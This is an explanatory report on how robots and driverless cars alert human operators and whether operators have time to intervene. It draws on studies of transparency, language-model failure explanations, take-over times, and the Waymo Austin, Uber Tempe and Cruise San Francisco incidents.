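
Take the warehouse robot with plastic wrap round its wheel. A complete alert might contain the following.

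| Content | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Robot 12 has stopped in aisle 7 with its left wheel blocked | The supervisor goes to the wrong robot |
| Evidence | Motor current twice the normal level for 30 seconds; photograph of the wheel | The supervisor has to walk there to find out whether the alert is real |
| Likely cause | Plastic wrap | The supervisor arrives without a knife to cut it |
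| How sure the software is | Right in 8 of the last 10 such cases | The supervisor treats a guess as a fact |
| What the robot will do next | Stay still until someone presses "resume" | The robot moves while someone's hand is under it |
| What the person should do | Remove the wrap and check that the wheel turns | The supervisor restarts the robot without clearing the wheel |
| By when | 14:10, when another robot needs the aisle | The supervisor drops more urgent work, or comes too late |

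An alert should separate the evidence from the likely cause because they can be wrong in different ways. The robot measures the motor current and infers the plastic wrap from it. If the alert combines them as "plastic wrap has blocked the left wheel", a supervisor who finds no plastic may decide it was a false alarm and send the robot off with a failing motor.

An alert can open with what happened, what the person should do and by when, and leave the rest one tap away. At four words a second, a 60-word alert takes 15 seconds to read, and a ten-word one takes less than three. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital robot that works roughly like this. It patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends an alert to all the staff's phones if it finds a patient on the floor or has an internal failure. Staff can then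 open an explanation.

### How much of the robot's reasoning to show

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen et al., 2014), a report for the US Army, presents a model for deciding what to show an operator. The model, usually called SAT, builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. It has a level of information for each step. Level 1 covers the robot's current state, goal and plan. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds what it predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is.

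When a pallet blocks the warehouse robot's usual aisle, a level 1 display would show that the robot is taking aisle 9 to the packing station. Level 2 would add that a pallet is blocking the usual aisle, and level 3 would add that the trip should take four minutes but could take six if aisle 9 is busy. With level 1 alone, the supervisor can see that the route is unusual but not whether it is a problem.

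All three levels describe the robot's view of the situation, which can be wrong. After the robot picks up the wrong box, a display that follows the model would show the right product name, a matching label and a score of 0.98. A photograph of the box beside a picture of the ordered product would be more useful, because a person can compare them without relying on the recognition software.

Mercado and colleagues tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As the display covered more levels, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no rise in workload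 or response times. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found generally better situation awareness and performance, without a consistent rise in workload.

Gebellí and colleagues, however, cite earlier work suggesting that too much detail can overload people and reduce their attention. Both findings could be right, because extra information takes time to read but can also save people from searching for it, as the alerts did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with the robot Spot. Displaying a reason probably saves work when the operator would otherwise have looked for it, and adds work when the reason is obvious. Failing to find a rise in workload also doesn't show that there was none, especially if participants had plenty of time to read.

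### Lights, sounds, movement and screens

| Channel | Suits | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | Simple status for anyone nearby, even in a noisy place | Few distinct messages; useless to someone looking away |
| Sound | Attracting people who are looking elsewhere | Gets lost in noise; hard to tell which robot it came from |
| Vibration | Reaching one person privately through a phone or wristband | Carries little information; easy to miss while moving |
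| Motion | Showing people nearby what the robot is trying to do | They must be watching, and the movement must be safe |
| Map | Showing where a robot is and which robots need help | Doesn't show what is wrong |
| Video replay | Brief events that ended before the operator looked | Takes time to watch; limited to what the camera saw |
| Augmented reality | Drawing a planned path or a hidden part over the real scene | Needs a headset or tablet; a misaligned drawing points to the wrong place |
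| Text | Causes, instructions and deadlines | Takes time to read; needs a shared language |

Channels that attract attention quickly tend to carry little information, so designers often combine them with more detailed ones. A wristband can buzz to make the supervisor look at a screen, where a map shows the robot and a line of text describes the problem. Video replay helps with events such as a bump to somebody's ankle, which leaves no trace by the time the supervisor opens the live view. The screen has to label the replay clearly and show when it was recorded, or the supervisor may mistake it for live video.

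Lights suit a meat plant, where noise can drown out sounds and workers are busy with other jobs, so Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, fitted them to a robot arm that cuts pork with an electric carving knife. The lights are green in normal operation, yellow when a hand comes near the robot's working area, and red when a hand enters it. They also turn red when the knife touches something hard, such as bone, and when the robot has finished a cut but has low confidence that it succeeded.

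The three meanings of red require different responses. If a hand is in the way, the worker only has to move it, and the robot carries on by itself. If the knife has hit bone, the robot has abandoned the cut, and somebody has to find out what happened. If the robot is unsure about a finished cut, somebody has to inspect the meat. A worker who has learned that stepping back clears the red light may step back and wait in all three cases. Different flash patterns, or a few words on a screen, would show workers which case they are dealing with.

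People also need to know how far they can trust the lights. In 50 trials, the camera system missed three hands, so it detected 94% (the paper gives 96%). The light would not have turned red for those three, so workers can't assume the robot has detected them when the light isn't red. Some people also can't easily tell red from green. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driverless taxi company tests its remote assistants for colour blindness. A factory could do the same or, more simply, give each colour its own position, as on a traffic light.

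The meat robot also displays its uncertainty about a cut as a percentage. The robot photographs the meat before and after the cut and measures how far it moved, because a knife that hits bone tends to drag the meat along. A formula then converts the distance *d* into a number between 0 and 1:

uncertainty = (e^(β*d*) − e^(−β*d*)) / (e^(β*d*) + e^(−β*d*))

where engineers choose β to make the robot more or less sensitive to movement. In one test, the meat moved 2.9 centimetres and the result was 46%. An operator could easily read this as a 46% chance of a bad cut, but a different β would have given a different percentage for the same piece of meat. The researchers also designed the test cuts to hit bone, so the results can't tell us how often a cut with a score of 46% is bad. "The meat moved 2.9 cm" would be a more honest message, and a butcher could probably make better use of it.

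Parekh and colleagues demonstrated the robot to 20 experts, ten from meat processing and ten from robotics. The experts rated versions with the new safety and communication features as safer, more useful and less in need of monitoring, and 17 of the 20 preferred the automatic stop to a manual emergency button. On average, they ranked the lights and the planning screen about equally. They also ranked the robot that displayed its planned cut about the same as one that did not, so the rankings support transparency less strongly than the ratings do. The study collected opinions on demonstrations and did not measure whether the lights helped anyone respond sooner or more correctly.

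A robot can also communicate a failure through its movement. If a robot that cannot lift a heavy cup just stands still, people nearby can't tell whether it is stuck, switched off or waiting. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) wanted people to see both what a robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. Their program searched for the movement most similar to the successful task that the robot could physically make. For the cup, the gripper stays still while the rest of the arm moves as if lifting. In their user study, such movements communicated both the goal and the obstacle, and made people more willing to work with the robot in future.

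Acting out a failure works for physical limits that people recognise from experience, such as weight or a locked door. It would not work when the robot handles the wrong box, because the movement succeeds and there is no failure to act out. It is also a poor choice when movement could make things worse, for example if the robot's arm has caught somebody's sleeve.

### Explanations that help people find a fix

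An accurate explanation can still leave a person with no idea what to do. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested explanations from a robot that fetched and placed objects in a home. Participants without robotics training learned that the robot had failed and had to identify the failure and a solution. The experiment compared five groups. One received no explanation, one learned only which action had failed, and a third also learned the circumstances that made the action fail. The other two groups each received one of these two explanations together with a history of what the robot had already done successfully.

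Explanations with both context and history helped participants most. For the warehouse robot, "could not pick up the box" describes only the action. Adding "because another box is on top of it" gives the context and lets the person see what to do. Adding the history, that the robot reached the right shelf and found the box, rules out problems with navigation and recognition. In a second experiment, explanations generated by a neural network worked about as well as handwritten ones, even in an office that was not in its training data. However, the participants were judging a small set of known failures, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures for which nobody has prepared an explanation.

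People also need less explanation of a problem they have seen before. Gebellí and colleagues designed a system that lists what each user has learned about the robot and estimates whether they still remember it. The estimate follows a forgetting curve, *P* = e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the explanation and λ sets the speed of forgetting. With λ = 0.02 per day, a nurse would have an estimated 87% chance of remembering a fact after a week and 55% after a month. The system then selects one of four levels of detail, from a single sentence to a full explanation.

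The researchers compared three versions on simulated conversations, repeating each test case 70 times for each of two robots. The best-performing version wrote a full explanation and then shortened it, cutting detail only when the user had relevant knowledge. No real users took part, so we don't know whether the shorter explanations were easier to act on. The system also counts a fact as learned once an explanation has mentioned it. A nurse who skimmed the first explanation during a busy shift would therefore get a shorter second one, even though the longer one might help.

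### Explanations written by language models

Handwritten explanations cover only the failures their writers thought of, so researchers have turned to language models. They usually convert the robot's data into text and ask a model for the cause. An early example, REFLECT (Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song, 2023), summarised camera images, sounds and the robot's actions at several levels of detail. It then used a language model to look for the first step that had not achieved its purpose and explain why.

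The explanation can be no better than the summary it is based on. If the program that describes the images doesn't mention the transparent wrap round the wheel, the language model has to infer a cause from the other details, and may attribute the problem to a worn motor. The supervisor couldn't tell from the explanation that an important detail was missing. A vision-language model may also fail to detect the robot's mistake, as those tested by Zhou and colleagues often did when a robot arm headed for the wrong compartment.

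Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, let the operator question the explanation. Their system, AURA, works with a small remotely operated submarine and a simulated copy that receives the same commands. A program compares the two and raises an alarm when they differ by more than usual. The diagnosis then has four steps:

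1. A small language model receives the differences, such as thruster outputs, heading and depth, and describes the problem in words.
2. A larger language model searches manuals and engineering forums, ranks the possible causes and presents the likeliest one with its evidence.
3. The operator can question it, add facts that the sensors can't measure or suggest another cause, until they settle on a diagnosis.
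4. The system stores the confirmed diagnosis and retrieves it when a similar anomaly occurs.

For example, the first description of a compass problem might state only that the submarine's heading is 35 degrees when it should be 2. After an operator traces the error to magnetic interference, the description of the next similar error would mention interference and suggest looking for large metal structures nearby. The language models can't control the submarine, so a wrong diagnosis causes harm only if the operator acts on it.

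Buchholz and colleagues tested AURA in a water tank, where they pushed the submarine off course or obstructed it as it changed depth or turned. They compared an empty memory with one that held five earlier diagnoses, and ran the comparison five times for each type of anomaly. An expert scored how specific the first description was, from 1 (incorrect or too vague to use) to 5 (the exact cause). With the earlier diagnoses in memory, the average score rose from 2.7 to 4.8, and the number of exchanges needed to reach a diagnosis fell from 6.2 to 1.8.

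These results show that stored cases made AURA more specific and the conversations shorter. The researchers had caused the anomalies themselves and so knew the true causes, but they did not report how often AURA's first explanation was wrong. A conversation ended when the operator was more than 90% confident in a diagnosis, so a convincing wrong answer could also have produced a short conversation. The scoring also favoured the stored cases, because a description had to draw on past events to score a 3. One expert did all the scoring.

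Stored diagnoses can also spread mistakes. If an operator confirms a wrong cause, AURA saves it and may suggest it again, and the next operator is likely to take it more seriously because a colleague apparently confirmed it. Buchholz and colleagues argue that no single wrong entry can dominate, because the system ranks all stored cases by similarity. This argument is more convincing for a memory with hundreds of cases than for one with five, where each type of anomaly had only one or two examples. Similar symptoms can also have different causes. In the paper's example, a snagged tether makes the submarine lean to one side, and then a new anomaly occurs in which a shifted load tips it in another direction. A system that had learned only about tethers might well diagnose a snagged tether again.

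Research on language models outside robotics suggests that fluent explanations can mislead. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model was to have answered factual questions correctly. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants judged text on a screen. An operator beside the robot can check the wheel, but a remote assistant often has only the explanation and a camera image.

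Whether an explanation is worth having therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how much a wrong one costs. Suppose a supervisor needs ten minutes to fix a robot without an explanation, four with a correct one, and 20 with a wrong one, because of the time spent on the wrong repair. A correct explanation saves six minutes and a wrong one costs ten. If a share *w* of explanations are wrong, they save time on average when

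6(1 − *w*) > 10*w*

that is, when fewer than 37.5% are wrong. The limit would be much lower if a wrong repair could send a dangerous robot back to work. Researchers could measure all of these quantities by giving some operators correct explanations, some wrong ones and some none, then timing their repairs.

Until such measurements exist, the best protection is probably an explanation that the operator can check. AURA's scoring scale gives a 4 to a description that names a likely cause and suggests a test to confirm it, and alerts could do the same. For the warehouse robot, the alert could suggest lifting the wheel and turning it by hand. If the wheel turns freely, the supervisor knows within a few seconds that plastic wrap isn't the problem.

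### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless car in Austin, Texas, detected an unusual situation, stopped and sent a person a question about it. The person answered incorrectly, and the car broke the law as a result. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

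At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of a road with no central divider. Students were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody crashed.

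The NTSB has not determined the cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January, when the investigation opened, that it could take 12 to 14 months. Other Waymo cars had passed school buses in Austin, and federal regulators later began to examine whether a software fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw, how long they took or what answers the screen allowed, so what follows about wording, images and second checks is inference from the published facts.

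The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that the signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. If the screen offered only yes and no, an unsure agent would still have to pick one. Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would distinguish these cases. The question also left out the consequence of the answer. Adding "If you answer no, the car will drive past the bus" would have shown the agent which mistake was dangerous.

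The evidence shown with an alert may matter as much as its wording. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so they can look switched off in a still image, while a clip of a few seconds would show them flashing. Three cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus before the question went out, and any of them could have briefly blocked the view. An agent who saw several cars pass the bus might also have concluded that the bus was not loading. An outline round the bus and an enlarged view of its stop arm would have drawn the agent's attention to them.

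Designers face a harder choice over whether to show the car's estimate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters from seven companies about their remote assistants. In one, Zoox, another driverless taxi company, explains that its staff can access what the vehicle's sensors pick up, including sound, and its planned actions. This gives them context, but a person who sees that the software has classified the signals as inactive may simply agree. One solution is to collect the person's answer before showing the car's estimate, then let them reconsider if the two differ.

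Waymo's system also gives agents little reason to think that any one request is important. Waymo writes in its letter that the car may request more context even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Agents who learn this from experience may take each request less seriously. Waymo also measures their performance by correctness and handling time, but does not say in the letter how it weighs the two. It is not known whether either of these factors affected the agent in January.

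Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared remote assistance to phoning a friend, and the company maintains that the car can reject advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the January incident casts doubt on such assurances. It also asks but does not establish whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had made the images out of date. The licence question may not apply, because the Waymo agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines rather than Michigan.

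The car might have followed bad advice for a simpler reason. Waymo's example of rejected advice is a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected an approaching cyclist, which it could do with its own sensors. But the car in Austin had asked the agent about the thing that made it illegal to drive on. With no cyclist or child directly in its path, a check for collisions could have found nothing wrong.

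A second check would have helped only if it required stronger evidence before the car moved. Suppose the car thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. If driving past an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay where it is until this chance falls below 1 in 101. A second "No" from an agent whose mistakes were independent would bring it down to about 0.4%, low enough to proceed. But if the second agent saw the same poor image and repeated half of the first agent's mistakes, the chance would still be above 8%. The second agent therefore needs a different view or a later one.

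The car could also have taken a "Yes" as confirmation that it should wait, but stayed stopped after a "No" until its own cameras showed that the stop arms had folded in or the bus had left. Waiting usually takes a minute or two, while acting on a wrong "No" could kill a child. But a car that mistakes a parked bus for a loading one could then block a lane for much longer, so a person would still need some way to overrule it after a closer look.

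### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state.

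The article does not prescribe what an alert must contain, and its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the system, so a robot that displays only a red light might satisfy it in one workplace but not in another. But an operator can hardly interpret a score correctly without knowing what it measures, so the meat robot's 46% would be hard to defend as it stands. The duty to guard against excessive reliance also seems relevant to fluent explanations, since a company could meet the requirement to explain an anomaly with an explanation that people trust too much.

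Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain AI systems in employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars or to many drones. The Act leaves those to EU vehicle and aviation law, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules in those areas.

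## Whether the operator has time to act

An operator can receive an accurate alert, understand it and still be too late. Whether they can act in time depends on how soon the harm will happen and how long each step takes.

### A time budget

The steps happen one after another, so their times add up. An operator can prevent the harm only if

detection + transmission + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the robot's response < time to harm

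The table applies this to two invented cases, and all its values are assumptions. In the first, a test car with a safety driver at the wheel is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the second, a warehouse robot has lost track of its position and is rolling at half a metre per second towards the edge of a loading dock 10 metres away, while its supervisor works in another part of the building.

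| Step | Car (seconds) | Warehouse robot (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 3 |
| Transmission of the alert | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Noticing | 1.0 | 5 |
| Understanding | 1.0 | 6 |
| Deciding | 0.5 | 2 |
| Acting | 0.4 | 1 |
| The robot's response | 1.4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4.9** | **18.5** |
| **Time to harm** | **5.0** | **20** |

If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it takes 2.9 seconds to stop and travels 29 metres. It would have covered that distance in 1.4 seconds at the speed it had before braking, so braking uses only 1.4 seconds of the time budget.

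The car stops less than two metres short of the obstacle. If the driver takes one second longer to look up, the car hits the obstacle at 36 mph. The warehouse supervisor has 1.5 seconds to spare, and could use that up by finishing a sentence before responding. A faster network would hardly help, because the supervisor's own steps take 14 of the 18.5 seconds. The robot would do better to brake as soon as it detects the problem, while most of the 10 metres remain.

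A time budget that works on average can still fail often, because people's response times vary. If the car's total time averaged 4.9 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, the car would hit the obstacle nearly half the time. Designers therefore need to plan for slow responses.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

An operator who has stopped paying attention can take much longer than a second to notice unexpected behaviour. One cause is vigilance decline, in which people miss more events the longer they watch. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge described came from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report its occasional double jumps.

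Another cause is complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually been right. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews the research. Psychologists have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is weaker in simple tasks. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

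Making a robot more reliable can make its operator less reliable at catching failures. Suppose a robot fails once in 100 hours and its operator catches 90% of the failures, so that one gets past the operator every 1,000 hours. Engineers then reduce the failures to one in 1,000 hours, but the operator now catches only half of them. One failure still gets past the operator every 2,000 hours, so the robot and operator together are only twice as reliable, even though the robot itself is ten times as reliable.

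### How long people need to take over

Most measurements of how quickly people intervene come from drivers who take back control of an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

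Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer on average to respond if they had been holding a device such as a phone. A visual task that left their hands free added only 0.29 seconds, so having to put something down seems to delay drivers more than having to look up. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

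Drivers also responded more slowly when they had more time. The longest average response time came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers who aren't in a hurry may check their mirrors or adjust their position before they take over, so the slower responses don't mean that long warnings are harmful.

Accidents depend on the slowest responses, which an average does not show. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean take-over time was about 1.12 times the median, so some drivers took much longer than most. If we assume a log-normal distribution (a common model for response times) with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.4. The true figures could be worse, because some studies left out drivers who never responded, and nearly all of them used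 simulators, where nobody can be hurt.

Take-over time also ends with the driver's first action, which may come before the driver understands the situation. Zhang and colleagues note that some studies found fast but dangerous responses, such as severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time. In *Transition to manual*, a 2014 simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. Newer work still often measures the first response. For example, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, distinguishes visual, auditory, physical and mental tasks but still uses take-over time as its outcome. A robot operator who has to choose a safe route may need much longer than one who only has to press "stop".

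### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with its one operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
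| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer round an object that it takes to be stationary |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
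| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software didn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds passed before it recognised the danger.

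Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash when the second was up, the software sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

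An alert at the start of the suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably still have been too late for the operator, because the average take-over time is more than twice as long. If the car had instead braked at its permitted limit from that moment, its speed at impact would have been about 18 mph rather than 39. The real speed would have been somewhat higher, because this calculation ignores any delay in the brakes.

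The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. This estimate is probably slightly too low, because the investigators subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. Based on the distances in their report, a driver who first saw the pedestrian as the road straightened would have had about 2.6 seconds instead of 1.9.

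About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With the same response time, she could have stopped the car if an alert had sounded a little over four seconds before impact. At that point, however, the software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle that was not in the car's path.

The software detected the danger late and alerted the operator even later, while she wasn't watching the road. Nobody could have understood the alert and acted on it in the remaining 0.2 seconds. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic braking to avoid interference with its own system. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the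 result and assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent test on a closed course, the system also either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor management of risk, its operators and their complacency as contributing factors. An attentive operator might have prevented the crash. Uber had made her attention the main safeguard, but it had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

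### San Francisco, October 2023

In Tempe, the software depended on a person to act, but in San Francisco a driverless car made its most harmful movement before a person could correct it. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which was operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) released a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

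Exponent was an outside reviewer, but its review was not fully independent. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis is blacked out. Koopman's later analysis of the crash (2024) relied mainly on the same two reports, so it is not a separate check on the facts.

According to Exponent, to avoid the pedestrian, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

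The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. But the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, driving another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. She was injured but survived. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own location.

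The car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after contact. It had not detected that a woman was underneath. The wheel sensors had shown one wheel turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. By the time this mismatch triggered a stop, the car had already dragged her.

Only seven seconds passed between the first stop and the last. To prevent the second movement, a remote assistant would have had to see the images, realise that the pedestrian was under the car and send a command before the car moved again. Notes from Cruise's internal interviews suggest that one remote assistant saw and heard the impact and that another saw the car "already pulling over to the side". This is weak evidence because Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, but it suggests that even people who were watching had no chance to intervene.

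Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A simple rule could make the car similarly cautious by keeping it still after any collision until a person has checked around and beneath it. The car might block a lane after a minor bump, but a person could clear it to move once the check was complete.

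### When the operator is somewhere else

A remote operator also has to wait for data to travel in both directions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about this delay and received figures that are hard to compare. The table gives the one-way delay in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | not given |
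| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

How much the delay matters depends on what the remote person does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no established limit for remote assistance. A remote driver makes constant small corrections, each based on an image that is already out of date. A remote assistant answers a question that may take several seconds to read and understand, so the 100-millisecond difference in delay between Waymo's American and overseas staff has little effect on the total response time.

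The delay probably doesn't explain the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin either. The agent was in Michigan, but with a delay of 150 milliseconds the image of a stationary bus would have been practically up to date. A much longer delay could have mattered, but nobody has reported one.

Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over, if the cars can't reach a remote assistant in time. This is a sensible default, but it works only if the car can pull over without help. A car that needs advice because it has interpreted the road incorrectly may also choose an unsafe place to stop.

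Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took over. The details are second-hand, because UA.News summarised an article by the news site Electrek, which found the cases in Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

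In July 2025, a remote operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Another hit a construction barrier in the same city at 9 mph in January 2026. In May, a car hit a tree stump in Houston. In August, one car hit a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph, and another hit a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph. According to UA.News, the August collisions caused only property damage, and neither car had passengers.

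Network delay could have contributed to the faster collisions. In half a second, a car covers two metres at 9 mph but only nine centimetres at 0.4 mph, so the slower collision in Dallas may instead have happened because the driver had a poor view of the gap between the car and the SUV.

We can't judge how dangerous remote driving is from five collisions, because Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, and they may do so mainly in difficult places where the software is already stuck. Waymo restricts remote driving more. It told the senator that specially trained staff can move a blocked car at up to 2 mph with fixed steering angles, but that they had never done so outside training.

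### Ways to gain time

The most direct way to give operators more time is to warn them earlier. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, updated software with better prediction recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Warning earlier usually causes more false alarms.

Driving more slowly also gives the operator more time, without requiring a better detector. In the example with an obstacle 100 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has 9.3 seconds for everything except braking, compared with 3.6 seconds at 20. When Uber resumed testing, it lowered its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. However, the journey takes longer, and on a fast road the difference in speed from other traffic could create a new hazard.

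A robot that can stop automatically does not depend on the operator's attention. Volvo's simulations suggest that automatic braking can work even about a second before impact. Uber removed its one-second suppression of braking and reported no increase in false emergency braking at up to 25 mph, but had not shown the same at higher speeds.

But stopping can also create danger. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unexpected braking, but the crashes show that sudden stops in traffic carry a risk. A car that stops on a railway crossing is also in danger. Cruise's car had the opposite problem, because it left a safe stop to look for a better place.

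Designers need different responses for different problems. A car that has lost a sensor may do best to drive slowly to the roadside, while a car that has just hit something should stay where it is. A warehouse robot holding a heavy load above somebody's foot can stop moving after a fault, but it should keep its gripper closed.

Attention monitoring is meant to keep the operator ready before anything goes wrong. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. If the crash car had sounded a chime after three seconds, the operator would probably still have had too little time, because her last glance began six seconds before impact and braking would have used about one of the three seconds left. But seven of her 23 downward glances in the last three minutes lasted at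 least three seconds, so earlier chimes might have made her put the phone away, and earlier reports might have led Uber to intervene.

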